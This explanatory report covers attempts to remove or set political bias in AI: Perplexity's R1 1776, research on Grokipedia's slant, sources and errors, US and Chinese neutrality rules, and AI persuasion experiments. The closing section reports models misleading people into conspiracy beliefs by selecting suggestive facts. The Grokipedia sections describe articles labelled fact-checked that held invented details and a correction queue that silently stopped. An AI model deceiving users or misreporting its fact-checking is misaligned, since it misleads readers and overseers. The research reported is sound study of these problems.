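In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that tended to refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or to answer with the Communist Party's position. Perplexity called its version R1 1776, a name that eWeek says symbolizes a commitment to freedom of information. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but it didn't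 disclose exactly where it got them.

The retraining clearly improved some answers. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which presents Microsoft's own retrained version of R1, compares responses to a question about the pros and cons of population control. The original R1 praised the Chinese government's policies and gave no cons. R1 1776 listed both, and mentioned the trauma and abuse that resulted from China's one-child policy.

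Perplexity's description of the model, *R1 1776*, calls the model's information "unbiased, accurate, and factual". But in the tests it describes, people and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade more than 1,000 sensitive questions or give overly sanitised answers. Perplexity also confirmed that the model was still good at mathematics and reasoning. The description doesn't report checking the answers against historical evidence, or asking people with different politics whether the answers were fair.

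Outside tests leave much the same gap, because they show whether the model answers but not whether its answers are slanted. Microsoft found that R1 1776 responded to 99.1% of about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, and had an AI judge rate the quality of its answers using guidelines about relevance. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship, but that a compressed copy still gave refusals in line with the Party's position.

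Perplexity removed R1's censorship by replacing one set of answers with another that it considered factual. The censorship wasn't a permanent part of the model, but removing it didn't uncover a neutral model underneath, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues. On Tiananmen, the new answers are surely closer to the truth, because the old ones concealed well-documented events. On Taiwan's political status, people disagree partly about who has the right to decide, and a factual answer can describe that disagreement but can't settle it.

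Measuring R1's bias also requires a standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics with those of other models, most of them Western, and found that R1's differed significantly. The study notes that different baselines could give different results.

Perplexity chose the 300 topics it used to train R1 1776 because China censors them. Training on those topics could make a model franker about the Chinese government without making it franker about the American one. Researchers could test this by asking the model matched questions about official secrecy in both countries and having historians check the answers against the documents.

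## What happened when an AI rewrote an encyclopedia to remove its bias?

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model Grok writes and edits. The project was much larger than Perplexity's, which changed one model's answers on about 300 topics. Musk had said that he wanted AI to rewrite the body of human knowledge and remove the falsehoods. He started with Wikipedia, the volunteer-written encyclopedia, which he called "Wokepedia".

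Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". The day after the launch, he added that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in "breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*. The promise to remove bias is harder to check than a claim about breadth or accuracy, because Grokipedia publishes no definition of neutrality. Researchers have had to supply their own baseline, usually Wikipedia itself or its rules.

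### The complaint against Wikipedia

Some evidence supports Musk's complaint. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, David Rozado found that Wikipedia tended to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes this tendency as mild to moderate. The paper also cites research that attributes Wikipedia's bias to its editors, who are predominantly Western, young, white and male, and to its reliance on sources written by similar people.

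An accurate encyclopedia will use more negative words about a politician who went to prison than about one who didn't, so a difference in sentiment doesn't prove slant. A fair test would have to compare people with similar records. Other research suggests that Wikipedia's bias shrinks with editing, since articles with more revisions show less of it, as Koch and Posztos (2026) note in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*. If editors correct what others miss, replacing them all with a single model removes that safeguard.

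### How Grok wrote the articles

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text. Musk said programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). xAI has not published the details. Grok evidently looked things up as it wrote, because *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) found that one published article still contained its calls to search tools.

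In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) modelled which Wikipedia pages were in the first version of Grokipedia and which of those Grok rewrote. With other features held constant, a page in the lowest popularity band had a 0.5% chance of inclusion, compared with 83% for one in the highest. Among the included pages, Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references and those where Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes, so it tended to rewrite the pages people had already checked and argued over most.

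Readers who thought a Grokipedia article was slanted couldn't edit it, but they could highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Grok, which had written the article, accepted or rejected the suggestion, and a public log showed the decision. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that in the first months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. By January 2026, Grok was proposing more changes than people were.

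### How much changed

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia at launch, with their Wikipedia counterparts. (Triedman is also a part-time contractor for a branch of the foundation that runs Wikipedia.) The researchers split each article into overlapping passages and used a model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how similar matching passages were by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

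About 56% of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, and some of them were copies too. The entry on an Indian power station had no notice but reproduced Wikipedia's typing error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok changed articles on controversial subjects more than others. On topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, average similarity was 0.73, against 0.82 elsewhere, and 93% of the articles lacked the notice, compared with 44% overall. Wikipedia's article on media bias in the United States began with the partisan newspapers of the eighteenth century, while Grokipedia's focused much more on a "left-liberal slant" in the mainstream press. But similarity scores are a poor measure of slant, because changing "massacre" to "incident" throughout an article would barely lower them.

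*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares 1,811 of the 2,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia versions. The Grokipedia versions were harder to read and averaged 14,200 words, against 9,360 for Wikipedia. Their similarity in meaning was 0.825, so most of the extra length was elaboration. The researchers later expanded the study to 17,790 pairs, Digital Watch reports in *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. About a third of the Grokipedia entries in this larger set closely resembled Wikipedia's, and Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. The rewritten entries on history, religion, and literature and art cited news outlets further to the right.

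### Which sources carry authority

At launch, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among tens of millions of citations, and an article about Stormfront might reasonably cite it. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article "Clinton body count", about a conspiracy theory, used InfoWars as an ordinary news source, with no warning about its reliability.

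A broader measure is the share of articles that cite at least one website on Wikipedia's blacklist. It was 0.6% for Wikipedia and 5.5% for Grokipedia, rising to 21.7% for Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics. Musk could object that this measure favors Wikipedia because its editors wrote the blacklist. Grokipedia also cites about twice as many sources, so each article has more chances to include a bad one. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also compared shares of all citations, using reliability scores from outside Wikipedia. Sources in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a smaller gap that still favors Wikipedia.

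The launch version included Grok's own words among its sources, with 1,050 links to conversations between users and the chatbot. One sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, was based on a conversation that began with a request to "dig up some dirt" on him.

A more recent paper, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), is the most detailed study of sources. It compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, all collected in September 2026. A Google model sorted their nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. Journalism made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic work made up 26.6% and about 10%. Grokipedia's share of citations to material by private individuals, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high as Wikipedia's, and its share to campaign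 groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as high.

Triedman and Mantzarlis seemed to find the opposite about scholarship, since 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic and only two of Wikipedia's were. The later study sorted citations by the work cited, not by website. Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive, which a count of academic websites misses. The studies' dates and samples also differ, but the later method is better for history because so much of the scholarship is in books.

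In the average article on history and society, 36% of Wikipedia's citations were academic, compared with 14% of Grokipedia's, while Grokipedia relied more on governments. The articles on the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and Lenin were among those whose sources differed most. The researchers didn't check whether the sources supported the text, and a government website can be more accurate than a scholarly book. But the type of source still matters, because governments and campaign groups are more likely than scholars to have a stake in how history is told.

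By then Grokipedia had also begun to cite itself, 269 times across 29 of the 1,000 articles. A self-citation adds no evidence and can make an old error look like a confirmed fact.

### Praise and blame

Hadad and colleagues looked at evaluative language in the introductions of 374 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, because many readers stop there. A language model marked each sentence that praised the subject and each one that dwelt on conflict or controversy. The two encyclopedias tended to praise the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.65 for geopolitics but only 0.47 for American politics. The American politics articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, including those on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Steve Bannon, had more praise and less controversy on Grokipedia. These extreme cases don't show how Grokipedia treats a typical politician.

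Vlahos and colleagues covered more countries and used more judges. They took 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, and gave both encyclopedias' articles on each to four AI models. The judges rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). This table gives the average distance from zero, so a higher number means more bias in either direction:

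| AI judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, the model from the company that made Grokipedia. Grok's gap was small, with 70.0% of the Wikipedia articles rated neutral and 65.6% of the Grokipedia ones. The judges differed widely in strictness. Claude rated a quarter of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral.

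The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own policy does, which could have favoured Wikipedia. The researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs without the definition, and 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. This suggests that the definition had little effect, though the models may have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training. Nobody has yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

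The researchers then used experts' scores of each politician's party to see which politicians the articles favoured. Grokipedia's articles were more positive about politicians from economically right-wing parties and more negative about those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's articles favoured politicians from these pro-equality parties, which gives Musk's complaint some support. But party ideology explained only 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings, compared with 22% for Grokipedia, which suggests that Grok replaced a weak political pattern with a stronger one.

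### Favouring the right or stretching the spectrum?

Koch and Posztos studied biographies of American politicians and reached a different conclusion. They compared 1,162 pairs of articles in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. For each sentence, a program that classifies political text estimated the probability that the writer supported conservatives and the probability that the writer supported liberals. An article's *lean* is the difference between these two probabilities, averaged over its sentences.

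For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The program put the probability that the author supports conservatives near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

In February 89% of Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Only 53% of Democrats did, which is close to an even split. The researchers then compared the lean with how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress, using a standard score *s* that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly:

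shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × *s*

A positive shift is a move to the right. Conservatives therefore move right and the most liberal politicians move left, which is why Koch and Posztos say that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum instead of favouring a party. But the stretch is larger on the right, where a Republican with a score of +0.6 moves 0.20 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left.

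To see whether Musk's own interests played a part, they compared 27 Republicans in races where his political committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies moved 0.172 to the right, and the second group's moved 0.156. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people the test could have missed an extra shift of up to 0.07. The test also can't detect a preference for Republicans in general, or for Musk's opinions on particular subjects. For example, Grokipedia's article on Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, repeated a criticism of his record as a prosecutor that Musk himself had made.

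The two studies agree about conservatives but conflict over liberals. In the first, a politician whose party was one standard deviation to the right of average on economics, and average on everything else, scored about 0.39 points more favourably on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. A politician whose party was one standard deviation to the left on economics and one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality scored about 0.23 points less favourably on Grokipedia. But the second study found that Grokipedia's authorial voice sounds more sympathetic to liberals when it describes the most liberal politicians.

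Both results could be true, because they measure different things. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing congresswoman, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". A program might classify a sentence full of her opinions as liberal, while a judge of the whole article might rate it as less favorable to her because it mentions the backlash. Koch and Posztos accept that their program can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. The samples also differ, with one covering cabinet members around the world and the other American politicians.

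There are at least three explanations for the stretch, and they predict different results if someone measures how favourably Grokipedia treats each politician compared with Wikipedia:

| Explanation | Left-wing politicians | Right-wing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia favours the right | Less favourable | More favourable |
| It writes about each politician as their supporters would | More favourable | More favourable |
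| It only describes their positions at greater length | No change | No change |

To decide between them, researchers could give people of different parties the same American biographies, with the encyclopedia's name hidden, and ask whether each sentence describes, praises or criticises its subject. They should look at the left and right separately, because the straight lines Vlahos and colleagues fitted can't show favour rising at both ends. They could also have another company's model write the same biographies from the same sources. If those were equally stretched, the cause would probably be how language models write about politicians rather than anything particular to xAI.

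Even then, the researchers would know only how Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia makes politicians sound more moderate than they are, making them sound somewhat less moderate would be an improvement. Someone has to check the sentences against the politicians' records to find out whether it does.

### Errors and obscure facts

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's two articles about him. One merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and describes a single man who had a minor league career, managed the Chicago White Sox and won a Pulitzer Prize. The other is only about him, and he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, despite a label saying that Grok had fact-checked it. Seven of the errors were details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him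 had no errors.

One man's biography can't give an error rate for millions of articles, but other evidence suggests that Grokipedia repeatedly merges identities. Saeed and Razniewski found an article that blended three people. In their factual check of Grokipedia, 79.1% of statements were true, 1.8% were false, and about a fifth fell in neither group. An encyclopedia they generated with their own AI system did better, with 86.0% true and 0.8% false. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta, who studies online manipulation, describes a more damaging error. Her original entry falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Grok had taken the claim from one of the team's critics.

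Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Grok was good at finding details in obscure online sources, and it added context that Wikipedia often lacks. He says Wikipedia's article on him dwells on trivial events, underplays bigger ones and contains no criticism of his work, and he thinks AI could help balance articles like that. This is a reason to have AI do research for human editors, who could have recognized that the journalist and the baseball player were different people.

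Competition may also have helped Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human editing. Editing increased most where the two versions differed most. Editors can use a rival account to find what to check, even if that account is often wrong.

### When corrections stopped

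In the summer of 2026 DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested edits had been waiting for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted a simple fact, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion also went undecided. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. About 480 pages that they could compare with archived copies had not changed since 24 April. xAI had announced nothing, and the form still accepted suggestions.

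By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Nearly all the suggestions in the sample were factual corrections, and Grok had approved about three-quarters of such corrections before the halt. At that rate, Grok would have accepted nearly 10,000 of the corrections in the queue.

The log of past decisions had also become an unreliable record of what Grok accepts. Suggestions were attached to particular passages, and a mass rewrite in March seems to have broken the links. Many edits once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected, even though some were still in the articles. Nine of the ten launch-week edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales had changed in this way.

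Grokipedia began accepting edits again at the end of September. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Mantzarlis checked its pages for ten countries that had changed leaders since April, and eight named the wrong head of government. Britain's page still listed Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Wikipedia's editors had made that change the same day.

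Losing a way to correct errors is worse than any single error because every error remains, including those nobody has found yet, and new ones appear as true statements go out of date. For example, "Starmer" was the right answer in April but later became wrong. The errors also spread through other AI systems, which had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. They had cited Wikipedia far more, roughly 25 million times, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never see the page it came from.

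Correcting slant depends even more on having a working way to challenge an article, because no quick check can settle whether it is slanted. Wikipedia's editors have their own biases, but its public history shows who changed a sentence, and its discussion pages show why others objected. Yasseri and Mohammadi argue that this makes bias visible and correctable, whereas Grokipedia's bias is hidden inside the model. Whatever their politics, readers who dislike a Wikipedia article can rewrite it, though they must then persuade the other editors. On Grokipedia they can only ask Grok for changes, and for five months those requests went unanswered.

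## What happens when a government sets the standard of truth for AI?

Nobody has to read Grokipedia, and xAI can't make other companies adopt its idea of neutrality. Governments have more leverage because they buy a lot of AI and write the law. The United States has used its buying power since 2025 to influence how language models handle history and politics, and China has used the law to do the same since 2023.

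### The American rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking*: the model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
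- *Ideological neutrality*: the model must be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order binds agencies, and it applies to companies only through their contracts with the government. It doesn't restrict the models that other companies build.

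Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask the vendor of any language model for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, content filters, bias test results, and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government's regulations.

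Each agency judges compliance for itself. The memorandum sets no common test or pass mark, so one agency could accept a model that another rejects. An agency could also approve a model based on its paperwork, without testing it. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system. The rules don't cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply them there too. His memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

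The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued in May 2026, requires vendors to test their models for bias, using pairs of mirrored prompts where feasible, and to repair at their own expense any bias the department finds. If a vendor doesn't comply, the department can withhold payment, switch off features, record the failure where it may hurt the vendor's future bids, or end the contract.

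The Pentagon followed with guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, called compliance mandatory and supplied three templates. One helps staff choose which documents to demand, and the other two contain wording for tenders and contracts. Army, Navy and other buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so the terms may vary even within the Pentagon.

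### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that the whole government can buy from, so its standard clause matters more than most. GSA circulated drafts of the clause in January, March and June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the president's order. It banned intentionally encoded judgments even if the user could see them, and let GSA keep its tests secret from the vendors it was testing.

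Contractors objected to the June draft of GSA's AI clause, which drew more than 75 comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of government suppliers said such contractors cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality".

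GSA published the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The quotations in Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, show how much had changed since March:

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
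| Intentionally encoded judgments | Banned | Not mentioned |
| What the government may test for | Bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and more | The same |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, for example, the vendor would now owe at most $500,000 for removing the system. However, the government's power to suspend a model grew. The "unbiased AI principles" also still apply, because the executive order binds every agency. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause no longer lists the principles, but a vendor must still show on request how it tests for violations of them.

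The clause is still provisional. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, and a formal rulemaking with another round of comments will follow, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### What the wording leaves out

The ban on encoded judgments covers only those that a developer encoded "intentionally". Much of the slant that researchers have measured was unintended, so the ban does not cover it. Nobody at Meta chose the effect that Chinese state media can have on a Llama model, and Gab's chatbot leaned left against its maker's wishes. A model could favour one party in nearly every answer without breaking the ban, as long as its developer did not intend it. The ban is better suited to written instructions, such as the one for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

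The sentence before the ban requires models to be neutral and doesn't mention intent, so an agency might still reject an accidental slant. The Department of Energy's clause clearly covers accidental slant because it applies to a model's behaviour, requiring that the model "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. But Holocaust denial is also a viewpoint, and an accurate model has to disfavour it.

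The ban exempts visible judgments, so it is partly a labelling rule. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so a company could presumably build a socialist or a Christian model if it did so openly. But the exemption applies only if the end user can readily see the judgment. A veteran who asks a benefits chatbot a question can't see a system prompt kept in a procurement officer's files. Even a user who reads the prompt may not notice what the model leaves out.

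The order also treats ideologies unevenly. The only dogma it names is DEI, under which it includes both the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Any historian could object to suppressed or distorted facts, but the order also treats these concepts as biased regardless of the evidence for them. Vought's restatement of the neutrality principle is more even-handed because it leaves out "such as DEI".

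### Did the US government segregate housing?

Suppose someone asks a federal agency's chatbot why Black and white Americans came to live in separate neighbourhoods. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured mortgages and so influenced who could buy a home. Its 1938 manual for valuers recommended deed restrictions that kept out everyone except people of the intended race. Anyone can check this part of the answer in the manual.

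Other parts are less certain. Private lenders and white homeowners were already discriminating, and economists disagree about how much the federal rules added and how much of today's wealth gap they explain. Whether the policy calls for compensation now is a moral and political question. These are four answers the chatbot might give:

| Answer | Truth-seeking | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
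| Describes the manual and the dispute over its effects | Meets it | Should meet it, though some readers will think it left-wing |
| Volunteers that the policy was "systemic racism" | Depends on the definition | Probably fails, since the order lists the concept as DEI |
| Says that lenders avoided risky districts, and omits the manual | Fails by omission | May look neutral |
| Gives equal weight to the claim that the government did not discriminate | Fails | Could pass the Department of Energy's wording |

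The first answer is the best, and the order permits it. A model can leave out the label "systemic racism" with little loss, because the reader learns more from the contents of the manual. If the user asks whether the policy was systemic racism, the model can discuss that too, because the user has prompted the judgment.

If an official regards the manual itself as a partisan talking point, the official could call the first answer "unsolicited ideological content", and a vendor that wanted to keep its contract might then train the model to give the third. Neither the order nor the memorandum specifies which principle prevails when an accurate answer looks partisan, or which of the four baselines for neutrality applies.

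### The case for the rules and the objections

Supporters argue that a chatbot on a government website speaks for the state to people of every party, whose taxes pay for it. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in pictures, a plain historical error that came from a deliberate choice in training. A buyer may reasonably ask whether a product has hidden instructions of this kind. The order also acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

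The evidence partly supports this argument. Most models favour left-leaning positions on American political questions, and owners have changed a model's politics with a few lines of text. Asking for the system prompt and bias test results takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to define truth.

Contractors reply that they can't promise neutrality, and research also supports them, since developers don't fully control what a model learns. The phrase "reasonable efforts" largely answers this objection, because it means vendors have to try but don't have to guarantee a result. Palantir's complaint is harder to answer, because a company that resells a model can disclose its own changes and choose a different supplier, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't own.

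Free-speech advocates worry more about who interprets the words. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She told Will the phrase could be code for deciding some content is "ideological" and refusing to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

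Supporters can answer that American courts generally let the government choose what it buys. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech on public matters. It is less clear whether a model's answers count as its maker's speech.

The rules could also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a vendor might instead change the model it sells to everyone. It could avoid this by giving federal users their own system prompt, which the memorandum allows. How many vendors do this probably depends on how much pressure they feel.

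That pressure can come from outside these rules. The March draft appeared shortly after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* puts it. That dispute was over military uses of AI, not political bias. A federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could make contractors more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon. A company in that position may change a model before any formal finding of bias.

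### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require anyone who offers generative AI to the public in China to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. The Communist Party decides what these words mean. The measures also ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, along with violence, obscenity and false information. They exempt companies and researchers who don't offer their systems to the public.

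Like GSA, the Chinese regulator softened its text after asking for comments. The April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final measures require only effective steps to make it more accurate, though they keep the political bans.

In China, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and has to register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that the provider has marked as forbidden. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted questions, which have to cover China's political system, history, and heroes and martyrs, so it can't pass by refusing to discuss the past.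 These pass marks are more precise than anything in the American rules, but the state still determines what counts as acceptable.

The tests belong to a wider campaign against *historical nihilism*, the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its claim to rule. A 2013 internal Party directive, known as Document No. 9, listed it among seven dangerous ideas. Since March 2020, rules on online content have banned distorting or denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs, and since March 2021, slandering them has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The internet regulator opened a hotline that April for reporting people who distort the Party's history. In 2022, a court sentenced the journalist Luo Changping to seven months in prison for a post that mocked Chinese soldiers who had frozen to death in the Korean War.

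An official account can mislead with few false statements, as the Chinese Communist Party's account of the famine of 1959 to 1961 shows. Demographers' estimates of the death toll mostly range from about 15 million to 45 million. In its 1981 resolution on its own history, the Party blamed the period's economic difficulties mainly on the errors of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation, together with natural disasters and cancelled Soviet contracts. It admitted "serious losses to our country and people" but gave no death toll. A model that repeated this account would acknowledge a Party mistake but omit the most important fact, which is how many people died.

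China has since tightened enforcement. A national version of the testing standard took effect in November 2025. In January 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for failing to stop banned content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

### How far the two systems are alike

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Agencies and the companies that sell them models | Anyone offering generative AI to the public |
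| When officials check | At purchase and during the contract | Before launch, for influential services, and afterwards |
| Penalties for a company | Withheld payment, suspension, loss of the contract, removal costs | Orders to correct, suspension, fines, prosecution for crimes |
| Penalties for a person who disputes the official view | None under these rules | Prison in some cases |

Americans who dislike the government's chatbot can use another and publish their reasons, and critics of the GSA clause got much of what they asked for. Chinese companies can comment on how strictly the state should test a model, but they can't safely argue in public that the Party's account of its own history is wrong.

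In all these systems, officials decide whether an answer is true or neutral, and they can be wrong even when they are honest. If the Department of Energy had tested language models in 1982 against the Los Alamos report on Kyshtym, it would have marked down any whose answers matched Medvedev's account. But American scientists who disagreed with that report were free to publish their reasons, a freedom that scientists at Mayak did not have.

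## What is at risk if most people are corrected by the same system?

A single standard of truth can spread without a government imposing it. If most people use the same AI to check what they read about history and politics, they will share its mistakes along with its corrections. The harm depends partly on how easily an AI can change people's minds.

### How far AI can move beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, provided influential evidence that AI can correct firmly held beliefs. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

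The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued either for or against the theory. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in a second experiment with different people. In both experiments, people who heard the case for a theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger than people who heard the case against it did. The two groups rated the AI as about equally unbiased.

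When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it worked about as well as before. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model seems to have misled people mainly by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context.

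Results also varied by model. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. A second conversation that corrected the first one's false claims brought belief below its starting level. But if everyone relied on one AI, they would have that second conversation with the same system that had misled them.

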